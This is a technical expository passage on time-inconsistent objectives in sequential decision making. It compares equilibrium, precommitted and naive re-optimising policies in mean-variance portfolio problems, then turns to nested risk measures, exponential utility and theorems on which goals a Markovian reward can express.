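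The only equilibrium is to do nothing, which has zero cost from every moment. If the later selves leave a positive total, the current self lowers its cost by running at −1, and if they leave a negative total, by running at 1, so it always pushes the total back towards zero. Since the total is zero at the end, it can never build up as one works backwards.

Another plan, which runs at 1 while the weight is 1 and at −1 while the weight is 6, does better. The total ahead then stays positive until the end, so the agent incurs a cost at the low weight and collects a gain at the high one. The plan's cost is $-1/32$ from time 0, negative from every moment before the end, and zero at the end, so every self with anything left to decide prefers it to the equilibrium.

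An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two people do worse by each acting in their own interest, typically because neither can trust the other. Zhang argues that a single agent doesn't have this excuse, because it has no reason to treat its later selves as opponents. A good strategy should be time-consistent, and no other strategy should be better from every moment. The precommitted policy meets the second requirement by definition but is generally not time-consistent. The equilibrium is time-consistent, but another strategy can be better from every moment. Zhang doesn't claim that the better plan in the example is optimal, and leaves open what should replace the equilibrium.

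In discrete time, the selves can't all prefer another plan to the equilibrium, because the last self already does as well as it can. But Zhang notes that all the others may, and an example with a chore comes close. Suppose a person can do a chore on each of ten days, with a reward of $-3$ that day and $4$ the next. The person counts today's reward in full and every later reward at half. Doing the chore today is worth $-3 + 2 = -1$, whatever the other selves do, so in equilibrium the person never does it. Yet with $k$ days left, doing it every day is worth $(k-3)/2$ to the current self, which on the first day is 3.5, compared with 0 for the equilibrium. The first seven selves would prefer to do the chore on every remaining day, the eighth is indifferent, and only the last two would prefer the equilibrium.

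The natural reply is that agreeing on a plan doesn't ensure that it is carried out. In Zhang's example, a self in a stretch with weight 1 has a positive total ahead of it, so it could lower its cost by running at −1 when the plan calls for 1. In the chore example, each of the seven would rather the programme began tomorrow. An agent able to hold itself to such an agreement could precommit, and the equilibrium policy was meant for agents that can't. On this view, the gap between the two scores measures how much the agent would gain from being able to commit.

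That reply works for Strotz's savers, but a designer who can fix a machine's later actions only lowers its score by computing an equilibrium. The reply is strongest when the later decision-maker is a different person, such as next year's fund manager. But then the selves are separate players, and Zhang's reason for expecting them to cooperate no longer applies.

Memory can partly solve this problem when there is no last day. In a modified chore example, each night there is a 10% chance that the arrangement ends, along with the next day's payment. Doing the chore once is then worth $-3 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 4 = -1.2$, so never doing it is still an equilibrium. Doing it every day is worth 1.5 to each self. If every self follows the rule "do the chore as long as no earlier self has skipped it", skipping today means that all later selves skip too, which is worth 0, so the current self does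 the chore. This rule is therefore also an equilibrium, and every self prefers it to never doing the chore.

The recursion over current states can't find such a rule, since the state would have to record whether anyone has skipped. With a fixed last day, the selves won't follow the rule, because the last self skips whatever the earlier ones did, so the one before it skips too, and so on back to the first. Even without a last day, the rule relies on a threat that the agent has reason to drop. After one lapse, every later self is supposed to skip, which is worth 0 to each of them, while forgiving the lapse and starting again would be worth 1.5.

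## Re-optimising at every step, and a portfolio problem that compares all three

An agent that starts again after a lapse treats the past as irrelevant, and a re-optimising agent does this at every step. The naive agent re-optimises by mistake, but an agent can also do it deliberately, knowing that it will keep none of its plans.

### Letting bygones be bygones

A re-optimising agent never gives anything up for outcomes it can no longer reach, unlike the precommitted agent, which does so when it takes $a$ at $y$ in the Safe/Enter problem.

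An investor who constantly re-optimises also keeps its original attitude to risk. Van Staden, Dang and Forsyth (2021) report in *On the Distribution of Terminal Wealth under Dynamic Mean-Variance Optimal Investment Strategies* that Vigna showed this is the only one of the main approaches to mean-variance investing that keeps that attitude at every moment. A precommitted investor acts as if its preferences kept changing. Cui and colleagues point out that at any later date, the rest of the precommitted plan is optimal for some weight on the average return, but that this weight depends on current wealth. If the weight turns negative, which it can, the investor acts as if a lower average were better.

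Re-optimising is also standard engineering practice. In model predictive control, a planner works out a sequence of actions, carries out the first, observes the result and plans again. With a standard objective and a correct model, re-planning does no harm, because the new plan is as good as the rest of the old one. Re-planning also lets the planner correct its errors when the model is wrong. A designer who adds only a variance penalty to such a planner gets the naive policy without choosing it.

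An agent can re-plan without re-evaluating its goal, so the need to use new information is a weaker argument than it seems. The precommitted policy already responds to every event that the model allows for. If the model is wrong, the agent can correct it, work out which guess $m$ of the average return it would have made at the start with the corrected model, and plan the remaining steps with that guess. It becomes naive only if it makes a new guess from its current state.

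### Dynamic optimality

Pedersen and Peskir gave the deliberate version of re-optimising a formal definition in 2017 and called it dynamic optimality. As van Staden and colleagues state it, a policy is dynamically optimal if its action at every time and level of wealth is the first step of some plan that scores at least as well from there as any plan with a different first step. (Basak and Chabakauri had already used "dynamically optimal" for their equilibrium portfolio, which is a different policy.)

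A dynamically optimal investor makes the same trades as a naive one, but their beliefs differ. The naive investor wrongly predicts its own behaviour and would be surprised by a record of its trades. The dynamically optimal investor makes no such prediction and rejects the view that it should be bound by an earlier self's score.

The main objection is that the definition judges each action by a plan that the agent does not carry out. In the Safe/Enter problem, entering and then taking $b$ are both dynamically optimal, but together they form the plan that scores lowest when evaluated from the start. Chen and Zhou therefore reject the name, arguing that a time-inconsistent problem has no dynamically optimal policy because the agent's actual behaviour can differ greatly from every plan used to justify its actions.

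If the starting self's score is irrelevant to an agent that has disowned it, as a defender can reply, then the agent has no standard by which its behaviour over a whole episode is good. Each action is best only if the later selves carry out the current plan, and the agent knows that they won't.

### Three investors in one market

A portfolio problem with exact solutions shows how much the choice between the three policies matters. In a Black–Scholes market, an investor divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one whose price moves continuously and at random, with constant average growth and constant volatility $v$. Here the safe asset pays no interest. The Sharpe ratio $s$ is the risky asset's average growth rate divided by $v$. The investor starts with wealth $x_0$, trades continuously until time $T$, can borrow without limit, and wants to maximise

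$$\mathbb{E}[X] - \frac{c}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X),$$

where $X$ is final wealth. Let $\theta$ be the amount in the risky asset multiplied by $v$. Over a short time $dt$, wealth then grows by $s\theta\,dt$ on average, with variance $\theta^2\,dt$. The results depend on the horizon and the Sharpe ratio only through $a = s^2T$.

The equilibrium investor takes later holdings as given. Suppose that these don't depend on wealth. Later gains are then independent of current ones, so the current choice simply adds $s\theta\,dt$ to the mean and $\theta^2\,dt$ to the variance. The best choice maximises $s\theta - c\theta^2/2$, which gives $\theta = s/c$, or a holding of

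$$\frac{s}{cv}.$$

Every self faces the same calculation, so this constant holding is an equilibrium. The extended Bellman recursion gives the same holding. Over the whole horizon, the mean gain is $a/c$ and the variance is $a/c^2$. The score is therefore $x_0 + a/(2c)$, compared with $x_0$ for an investor who never buys the risky asset.

For the precommitted investor, Li and Ng's embedding replaces the objective with a target $K = m + 1/c$, where $m$ is the guessed mean of final wealth. The investor minimises the expected square of the final gap between the target and its wealth. If the current gap is $Z$, the expected value of $Z^2$ changes over $dt$ by $(\theta^2 - 2s\theta Z)\,dt$, which is lowest at $\theta = sZ$. The time left only multiplies the cost of a given gap by a constant, so this rule is best throughout. Under the rule, the average gap shrinks at rate $s^2$ and ends at $e^{-a}$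 times its initial size. It must also end at $K - m = 1/c$, so the initial gap is $e^a/c$. With current wealth $x$, the holding is

$$\frac{s}{v}\left(x_0 + \frac{e^a}{c} - x\right).$$

The mean gain is $(e^a - 1)/c$, the initial gap minus the final average gap. The expected square of the gap also shrinks at rate $s^2$, from $e^{2a}/c^2$ to $e^a/c^2$. Subtracting the squared average, $1/c^2$, gives a variance of $(e^a-1)/c^2$, so the gain in score is $(e^a-1)/(2c)$.

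The naive investor applies the precommitted formula afresh at each time $t$, with current wealth as the starting wealth and $T-t$ as the horizon. Wealth cancels out, which leaves

$$\frac{s}{cv}\,e^{s^2(T-t)}.$$

Adding up the means and variances over time gives a mean gain of $(e^a-1)/c$ and a variance of $(e^{2a}-1)/(2c^2)$. These formulas agree with those that van Staden and colleagues collect and prove. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 a year, $a$ is 0.16 for a one-year horizon and 1.6 for ten years:

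| Investor | Mean gain | Variance | Gain in score | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | $(e^a-1)/c$ | $(e^a-1)/c^2$ | $(e^a-1)/(2c)$ | $0.087/c$ | $1.98/c$ |
| Equilibrium | $a/c$ | $a/c^2$ | $a/(2c)$ | $0.080/c$ | $0.80/c$ |
| Naive | $(e^a-1)/c$ | $(e^{2a}-1)/(2c^2)$ | $[(e^a-1)-(e^{2a}-1)/4]/c$ | $0.079/c$ | $-1.93/c$ |

Over one year, the choice among the three hardly matters. For small $a$, the equilibrium investor scores about $a^2/(4c)$ less than the precommitted one, and the naive investor scores about $a^3/(6c)$ less than the equilibrium one. Over ten years, the equilibrium investor gets about 40% of the best achievable gain, and the naive investor scores lower than if they had never bought the risky asset. The naive investor does worse than not buying whenever $e^a$ exceeds 3, which at this Sharpe ratio happens for horizons longer than about 6.9 years.

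### Where the extra variance comes from

The naive and precommitted investors have the same mean gain, but the naive investor's variance is $(e^a+1)/2$ times as large, or about three times as large over a ten-year horizon. Suppose that $1/c$ is \$10,000, volatility is 0.2 and the horizon is ten years. The equilibrium investor always holds \$20,000 of the risky asset. The other two start with about \$99,100 in it, because they begin with the same plan.

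If both have lost \$10,000 after five years, the precommitted investor holds \$119,100 and the naive one \$44,500. If both have gained \$10,000, the precommitted investor holds \$79,100 and the naive one still \$44,500. The precommitted investor bets more after losses and less after gains, which pulls final wealth towards the target from below and keeps the variance down. After the loss, the precommitted investor acts like a new investor whose $c$ is 37% of the original. This kind of shift in risk preference is a drawback under Vigna's criterion.

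The naive investor's target moves with its wealth, so it never makes these corrections. Averaged over all episodes, the precommitted investor's holding at each date equals the naive investor's, so their mean gains are the same. The naive investor takes a large position at the start because it plans later corrections that would reduce the risk, but it doesn't carry them out. The equilibrium investor knows that no corrections will follow, so it holds less from the start.

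Trading at fixed dates leads to the same pattern. In Cui and colleagues' discrete-time formulas, the first plan's target is starting wealth plus a fixed amount (with interest added), and the target of a plan re-solved later is current wealth plus a smaller amount.

### The same average gain for all three

Over ten years, the naive investor's mean gain is about 2.5 times that of the equilibrium investor, but an equilibrium investor with a smaller $c$ can reach the same mean. Van Staden and colleagues therefore choose each investor's $c$ so that all three have the same mean, and compare the distributions of final wealth. They prove that the precommitted investor has the lowest variance and the naive investor the highest. The naive investor is also more likely than the equilibrium investor to end up below any given level of wealth that is less than the common mean.

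If $M$ is the common mean gain, the formulas give the following for the ten-year problem:

| Investor | Standard deviation | Chance of a loss | Chance of losing more than $2M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | $0.50M$ | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Equilibrium | $0.79M$ | 10.3% | 0.007% |
| Naive | $0.87M$ | 12.5% | 0.03% |

The precommitted investor usually ends close to its target, and its median wealth is the highest of the three. But because it bets more after each loss, it is far more likely than the others to suffer a large loss. The variance penalty doesn't prevent this, because many small deviations and a few very large ones can have the same variance. A designer who chose the objective to avoid large losses may prefer the equilibrium policy, even though it scores lower on that objective.

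The formulas allow unlimited borrowing and let the investor keep trading with negative wealth, so the exact numbers don't apply to real portfolios. Van Staden and colleagues note that numerical studies with realistic limits on borrowing also find a heavy lower tail for the precommitted investor. Those studies didn't include the re-optimising policy.

Equilibrium policies can also do poorly against simpler ones. Van Staden and colleagues prove that if the penalty on variance is inversely proportional to current wealth, the equilibrium investor does no better than one who keeps a constant fraction of wealth in the risky asset. For the same mean final wealth, the constant-fraction investor has equal or lower variance and an equal or lower chance of ending below any given level under the mean.

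### A limit that renews itself

Re-optimising is more dangerous when the designer limits the variance instead of penalising it. Suppose that the variance of final wealth may be at most $B$, and that the investor makes a new plan at each of $n$ equally spaced dates. Every plan uses the full limit for the time that remains. When $a$ is small, a plan spreads its variance almost evenly over its periods, so a plan with $k$ periods left uses about $B/k$ in the first of them. The investor then makes a new plan and again has the full $B$ available. The total variance is about

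$$B\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n\right).$$

With 10 dates this is 2.9 times the limit, and with 250 dates it is 6.1 times. The sum has no upper bound, so an investor who re-plans continuously has infinite variance. Each plan is within the limit when the investor makes it, so an auditor who checks only the current plan would never find a violation. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in Haviv's problem, where the agent renews its allowance only once.

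### Naive investing as a limit of frequent re-planning

In continuous time, joining up the first instants of all a naive agent's plans doesn't define a policy, because a plan followed only for an instant has no effect on wealth. Chen and Zhou instead divide the horizon into $2^n$ equal intervals. Their investor makes an optimal plan at the start of each interval and follows it until the next. As $n$ grows, the investor's wealth over time approaches a limit, and they define the naive policy as the one that produces this limit. The definition also works for other time-inconsistent objectives. In their view, Pedersen and Peskir had only conjectured a formula for one risky asset without explaining where it came from.

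Chen and Zhou prove that the naive policy is mean-variance inefficient from every starting time and level of wealth, meaning that another policy achieves the same mean with less variance. They also find that, in a Black–Scholes market, the naive investor always puts a larger share of wealth in the risky asset than an investor following either of two kinds of equilibrium policy.

In one of their cases, the penalty on variance is inversely proportional to current wealth, and the naive investor ends up with a higher mean than it planned for. Suppose the objective is the mean minus the variance divided by current wealth, with no interest and $a = 1.6$. The investor's first plan multiplies its wealth by 2.98 on average, but its actual trades multiply it by 7.22, and the variance is about 95 times the lowest possible for that higher mean. The investor holds a share of its wealth in the risky asset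 instead of a fixed amount, so gains compound, and each new plan raises the expected final wealth again. With a volatility of 0.2, the investor starts with almost five dollars in the risky asset for each dollar it owns.

The ordering depends on the objective. *Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) compares the equilibrium investor's holding with the average precommitted holding. The equilibrium investor tends to be more cautious over long horizons, but takes noticeably more risk than the precommitted investor over short horizons if the objective penalises the square of value at risk instead of variance.

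When the conflict comes from impatience, a naive agent can even take less risk than one who foresees their own later behaviour. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Hamaguchi and Tse, 2024) is about a fund manager whose performance is assessed at regular dates. The manager gives extra weight to the next assessment and gambles to avoid falling short of a benchmark. Hamaguchi and Tse find that an equilibrium manager, who foresees this behaviour, may borrow too much in bad times and invest too little in good times, and takes more of this kind of risk than a naive one.

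### From naive to equilibrium by watching oneself

A naive agent that acts in many episodes can notice that it doesn't follow its plans. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) use this observation to design a training procedure for problems in which an agent decides at each step whether to stop, as a gambler does in a casino. Barberis had found that a naive gambler may plan to keep gambling while winning and stop after losses, but then do the opposite.

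Hu and Zhou first record what the naive agent actually does at every time and state. In the next round, each self chooses only its own current action, assuming that later selves will behave as recorded. Hu and Zhou then record the new behaviour and repeat the round until the behaviour stops changing, at which point the agent follows an equilibrium policy.

In a tree with $T$ periods, where the state moves up or down by one at each step, this takes at most $T-1$ rounds. Each round extends the correct choices at least one step closer to the start, as in ordinary policy iteration with a fixed number of steps. The last two steps need no training because the agent has to stop at the last one, and one step earlier it has no later choices to get wrong.

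For this to work, the agent must learn about its own behaviour. More data about the environment alone would not help, since the naive agent's model of it may already be perfect. After one round of the Safe/Enter problem, the agent has recorded that it takes $b$ at $y$, so it chooses Safe at the start of the next round.

Hu and Zhou propose the number of rounds as a measure of how time-inconsistent a problem is. They find that gamblers who overweight small probabilities more strongly need more rounds. In the portfolio problem, however, the number of rounds doesn't reflect how much the naive agent's mistake lowers its score. The naive investor's holdings don't depend on its wealth, so an investor that takes them as given does best to hold $s/(cv)$ at every date. A single round therefore produces the equilibrium policy, whatever the horizon. That round raises the score by less than $0.001/c$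 over one year and by $2.73/c$ over ten years.

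## Replacing the objective with a consistent one

Hu and Zhou's procedure teaches an agent to predict its later selves, but the agent still disagrees with them. Precommitment and constant re-optimising don't remove the disagreement either, because they take the objective as given. On a fourth view, an objective that makes an agent disagree with its later selves is a poor statement of what the designer wants, and the designer should choose one that doesn't.

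Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, prove that optimal plans stay optimal for every possible set of policies exactly when the objective satisfies a form of monotonicity. Suppose two policies agree until time $t$, and one scores at least as high as the other at $t$, whatever has happened by then. Consistency requires that policy to score at least as high at every earlier time too. Mean minus four times variance does not meet this condition. In the Safe/Enter problem, switching from $a$ to $b$ raises the score at $y$ and changes nothing on the other branch, but lowers the score from the start.

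### Applying a risk measure at every step

A nested risk measure is monotone by construction. The designer picks a one-step measure $\rho$, which turns an uncertain value into a single number, and the agent applies it afresh at each step:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \rho\big(V_{t+1}(s')\big) \right\}$$

If $\rho$ is the average, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) proves that, under some continuity conditions, the equation also yields an optimal policy for a broad class of other measures, including CVaR. The policy depends only on the time and the current state, so the agent doesn't need to keep a running total.

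The one-step measure must be monotone, meaning that a better outcome never lowers the score. CVaR is monotone, but mean minus four times variance is not, because it ranks a certain 2 above an even chance of 2 or 3. If that measure were nested, the agent at the start would still want $a$ at $y$.

The drawback of nesting is that the score no longer describes the total return. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin twice and receives 1 for each head, and the designer cares about the worst half of outcomes ($\alpha = 0.5$). The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The worst half of episodes is the quarter that return 0 plus another quarter that return 1, so the CVaR of the total is 0.5. The nested calculation starts with the second toss. The worst half of that toss is tails, so it is worth 0 whatever the first toss gave. The first toss is worth 0 for the same reason, which makes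 the nested value of the game 0. If the agent can take a certain 0.25 instead of playing, it will play if it maximises the CVaR of the total, but take the 0.25 if it maximises the nested CVaR.

With ten tosses, the CVaR of the total is about 3.77, but the nested value is still 0, a return that occurs in one episode out of 1,024. The nested value also depends on when the agent learns the results. If it learned both results at once in the two-toss game, the nested value would be 0.5, although the distribution of the return would be the same.

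Bäuerle and Glauner's link to robust planning helps explain why the caution compounds from step to step. For CVaR and similar measures, $\rho$ is the lowest average over a set of probability distributions, so the agent in effect plans against an opponent who can change the odds at every step. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the opponent can double any probability, enough to make every toss come up tails. Over $T$ steps, the opponent can multiply the probability of a bad sequence by up to $2^T$. A designer can choose a milder measure for each step, but its level no longer corresponds to a fraction of episodes.

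### Learning with a nested measure

Ordinary Q-learning can update its estimates from one observed next state, because the value of that state is correct on average. Most risk measures are not averages over next states, so one observation gives a biased estimate. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, avoid the bias by defining new measures as averages over small batches. In the simplest version, a simulator draws two next states for the same state and action, and the measure is

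$$\rho(V) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\kappa)\,\frac{V(s'_1)+V(s'_2)}{2} + \kappa\,\min\{V(s'_1), V(s'_2)\}\right].$$

Each pair of draws then gives an unbiased estimate. The weight $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of caution.

Ruszczyński and Zhang also bound the total score the agent loses while learning. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as in standard problems, but it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For an eight-step problem with $\kappa = 0.5$, the factor that depends on the number of steps is about 49, compared with 8 in the standard case. They cite a lower bound for another nested measure showing that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in general.

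Their main experiment is an assignment problem in which eight jobs arrive one at a time, each with a random value between 0 and 1. The agent must immediately give each job to one of eight workers, and each worker can take only one job. The reward is the job's value times the worker's productivity. Ruszczyński and Zhang prove that the best risk-averse policy is the one a risk-neutral agent would follow if low-value jobs were more common. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the agent plans as if 62.5% of jobs had values below 0.5, instead of the actual 50%.

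They also tested a version with all-or-nothing rewards, and a "bandit" problem in which the agent divides capital among five options with unknown average payoffs. Each problem had eight steps.

| Problem | Average, risk-neutral | Average, risk-averse | Standard deviation, risk-neutral | Standard deviation, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 2.4488 | 2.4320 | 0.6076 | 0.5848 |
| Assignment, all-or-nothing | 2.4515 | 2.4273 | 0.8822 | 0.8713 |
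| Bandit | 13.0104 | 12.9604 | 2.4105 | 2.3438 |

In the basic assignment problem, the nested risk-averse agent earned 0.7% less reward on average than the risk-neutral agent, with a 3.8% lower standard deviation. Ruszczyński and Zhang attribute the small difference to the problem, which leaves the agent little control over risk. They compared the nested agent only with the risk-neutral one, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse the nested agent does than an agent that controls the risk of the total reward.

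A consistent measure also needs a fixed end date. Cohen and Elliott consider an investor who always measures risk a set distance ahead, such as one year from today. Similarly, under the Basel II banking accords, regulators calculate market risk over ten days and credit risk over a year. As the horizon moves, the investor evaluates a different outcome each day, so plans can change even though the measure is consistent. Cohen and Elliott find a weaker guarantee for some of these problems. When the investor changes a plan, the change would have looked like an improvement from the start if they had been able to consider it then.

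### The exponential exception

One family of risk-averse objectives both depends only on the total return and allows step-by-step calculation. An agent with exponential utility maximises

$$C(G) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta G}\right],$$

where a larger $\eta > 0$ means more caution. $C(G)$ is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that the agent considers as good as the gamble. For small $\eta$, it is close to the mean minus $\eta/2$ times the variance.

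The calculation works because the exponential turns sums into products. If $r$ is the next reward and $G'$ is the return after it, then $e^{-\eta(r+G')} = e^{-\eta r}\,e^{-\eta G'}$. Past reward multiplies the expected utility of every remaining plan by the same positive number, so it can't change which plan is best. The average of $e^{-\eta G'}$ is also the average of its branch averages, which gives

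$$V_t(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) - \frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta V_{t+1}(s')}\right] \right\}.$$

This is a nested risk measure whose value equals that of the same measure applied once to the total.

In the Safe/Enter problem, $\eta = 8$ corresponds to the earlier penalty of four times the variance. The agent takes $b$ at $y$, and from the start it values "Enter, then $b$" at about 2.09, compared with 2 for "Enter, then $a$" and 1.8 for Safe. The agent therefore prefers the same plan at the start and at $y$. The designer gives up the exact ranking of the variance penalty, which penalizes unexpectedly high returns.

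In the portfolio problem with $\eta = c$, the investor with exponential utility always holds $s/(cv)$ of the risky asset, just like the equilibrium investor with a variance penalty. Unlike the equilibrium investor, the exponential investor never wishes it could commit to a different strategy. Both have the drawback of holding the same dollar amount of the risky asset at any level of wealth.

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove that, for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, dynamic programming on the ordinary states can exactly optimise only the mean, the exponential utilities, and objectives that rank return distributions the same way as one of these. The result applies to objectives that depend only on the distribution of the return and vary continuously with it.

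Their proof relies on two requirements:

- Independence: if one distribution of returns is better than another, mixing both with the same third distribution must not reverse the order. A continuous objective with this property ranks distributions as some expected utility does. Variance penalties and CVaR fail here.
- Translation: adding the same amount to both returns must not reverse the order either. Among expected utilities, only linear and exponential ones meet this requirement. A square-root utility fails, because someone with that utility takes more risk when richer.

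Keeping track of the entire distribution of future returns doesn't add any objectives to the list. Nested CVaR has a Bellman equation, but it isn't a counterexample because its value depends on more than the distribution of the return. The theorem also doesn't apply if the state includes the reward so far, but this makes the problem larger. Even then, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) leaves open whether its method can optimise anything other than an expected utility in discounted problems without a fixed end.

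Discounting complicates the exponential case. A reward $t$ steps away is weighted by $\gamma^t$, so the agent has to use the risk aversion $\eta\gamma^t$ at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, its risk aversion halves in about 14 steps. The best policy therefore changes over time, and an agent that resets its risk aversion to $\eta$ at a later step may abandon the original plan. A designer may prefer the best policy that uses the same rule at every step, but *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) states that no earlier learning algorithm for small, tabular problems was known to find it.

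### Penalising uneven rewards

Another replacement is popular because it is easy to optimise. It penalises the variance of single-step rewards instead of the variance of the return. Let $R$ be the reward at a step drawn at random according to the policy's occupancy measure. The objective is $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$. Since it depends only on how often the agent receives each reward, it requires no running total. Bisi and colleagues showed in 2020 that it also limits the variance of the discounted return:

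$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, optimise this objective with the guess-the-mean trick. For a guess $y$ of the average reward per step, the agent solves an ordinary problem with the reward

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, r(s,a)^2 + 2\lambda\, y\, r(s,a).$$

It alternates between updating the guess and updating the policy, as before, and any standard algorithm can update the policy. Zhang and colleagues used TD3, a leading algorithm for continuous control, and got better results on simulated robots than earlier mean-variance methods.

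The replacement makes training easier, but the objective still contains a squared average, so it remains time-inconsistent. If the Safe/Enter problem gave its rewards of 2 and 3 at every step of a very long episode, the same reversal would occur at $y$.

The single-step variance objective can also penalise an agent that faces no risk. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Alternative to Variance* that if the policy, the environment and the rewards are all deterministic, the return has zero variance, but the single-step variance is positive unless all the rewards are equal. In their maze, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives a bonus. Raising the bonus from 10 to 20 increases the single-step variance on the safe path from 10 to about 36.4, although the path is just as safe.

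A shorter route in the maze crosses a square that gives a random reward of −15, −1 or 13, with an average of −1. Mean-variance policy iteration found the safe path when the bonus for reaching the goal was 20 but failed when it was 40. The modified reward may explain this. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a guess of $y = -1$, which is natural for an agent that has not yet found the goal, each ordinary step counts as −0.9, a bonus of 20 as −24 and a bonus of 40 as −128. Without discounting, ten steps followed by the smaller bonus total −33, which is better than the −90 from wandering for the full 100 steps. With the larger bonus, the total is −137, so the agent does better by avoiding the goal.

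Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy with the lowest single-step variance may not have the lowest return variance, but they consider single-step variance more efficient to optimise. It may also be the better objective for some tasks. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car may dislike an uneven ride even if every trip is equally uneven.

Luo and colleagues instead propose the Gini deviation of the return, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|G_1 - G_2|$, which is half the average gap between the returns of two independent episodes. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change it, and it grows in proportion to the rewards, whereas variance grows with their square. In the maze, raising the bonus from 20 to 40 also hurt three methods that penalise return variance, because squared returns make their updates more sensitive to the size of the rewards. In a simulated lunar landing, the Gini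 method earned about as much as a risk-neutral one and landed more often on the side without random rewards. The other risk-averse methods did not learn to land reliably.

The Gini deviation doesn't resolve the time inconsistency either. For an even chance of 2 or 3, it equals 0.25, the same as the variance, so with a penalty weight of 4 the Safe/Enter problem has the same scores as before. But nesting can make the objective consistent. Ruszczyński and Zhang's measure for pairs, applied at each step, is the mean minus $\kappa$ times the Gini deviation, because the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. This measure is monotone when $\kappa$ is at most 1.

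### Which goals a plain reward can express

The simplest way to get a consistent objective is to write the goal as an ordinary reward, but this isn't possible for every goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study rewards that depend only on the current state and action, with a fixed discount factor. For goals that combine several expected returns, they prove that such a reward exists only if the goal ranks policies by a weighted sum of those returns. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out maximising the lowest expected return, meeting a threshold on one return before maximising another, and giving one return absolute priority.

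For a single return, they prove that if $\gamma \ge 0.5$, a new return ranks every possible trajectory as the old one does only if it is the old return rescaled or shifted by a constant. Therefore, no reward of this kind can reproduce an exponential, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the return in every environment.

These results depend on what it means for a reward to express a goal. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank *all* policies as the goal does. If the reward only has to make the right policy optimal, the problem is trivial for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that the designer can give a reward of 1 for the policy's own action and −1 for any other, but the designer must already know the right policy to do this. Skalse and Abate add that training in complex environments rarely finds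 the best policy, so a useful reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

They also acknowledge that a reward can express any utility of the return if each state reveals the whole path that led to it. They give this case little weight because building the reward would take detailed knowledge of the environment. That objection is weaker if the designer adds the running total $w$ to the state, because the reward $u(w+r)-u(w)$ can then be computed without knowing the transition probabilities.

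Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be well thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that it holds for exactly those goals that satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility: any two options can be compared, preferences are transitive, they satisfy independence, and no priority is infinitely strong. The fifth requires that adding a first step scales the strength of every later preference by the same factor, which may depend on that step.

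That flexible factor reconciles the two papers on exponential utility. For non-negative rewards,

$$1 - e^{-\eta(r+G')} = \left(1-e^{-\eta r}\right) + e^{-\eta r}\left(1-e^{-\eta G'}\right).$$

An agent with exponential utility faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $1-e^{-\eta r}$ and a discount factor of $e^{-\eta r}$ that varies with the reward. Skalse and Abate's result excludes this solution because it assumes a fixed discount factor.

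Anyone who regards the axioms as requirements of rationality will conclude that every coherent goal can be written as a reward. Independence is the axiom in dispute. Bowling and colleagues defend it by arguing, for example, that a person who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate, since the chocolate is the same in both. They show that a limit on an expected cost violates independence. In Haviv's problem, for instance, $b$ is better than $a$ on its own but worse once the other region counts too.

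They trace a variance example to the axiom about time and suggest adding information to the state. This can give the agent the memory it needs to follow the best policy, but the objective still violates independence. For example, the Safe/Enter objective ranks a guaranteed return of 3 above a guaranteed return of 2, but ranks a 50% chance of each below a guaranteed 2.

Human goals may violate independence for good reason, as the preference for Diamond's coin toss does. A defender of the axiom can reply that the fair toss is part of the outcome, and a designer who records it can reward it. The fleet operator has no such way out, because the limit concerns an average over robots and no single robot's history shows whether the fleet has met it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, draw a practical lesson from the theorem. A designer who writes down a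 reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. (Abel is also an author of the theorem.)

The operator could still replace the limit with a fixed price for each step in a bad state. In the altered version of Haviv's problem, the right price is \$100. At \$90, every robot takes $b$ and the fleet breaks the limit. At \$110, every robot takes $a$ and the fleet earns \$2.50 less per step than the limit allows.

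## What value-based learners end up with

A designer who wants to keep the limit, rather than replace it with a penalty per unit of cost, can change only how a standard algorithm chooses its actions. This takes a few lines of code, but the agent usually doesn't end up with the policy that scores best from the start. Q-learning, the usual starting point, picks the action with the highest estimated return. The modified agent estimates several things for each action, such as an expected reward and an expected cost, or the whole distribution of future returns, and applies the nonlinear objective to these estimates each time it chooses.

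### Space Traders

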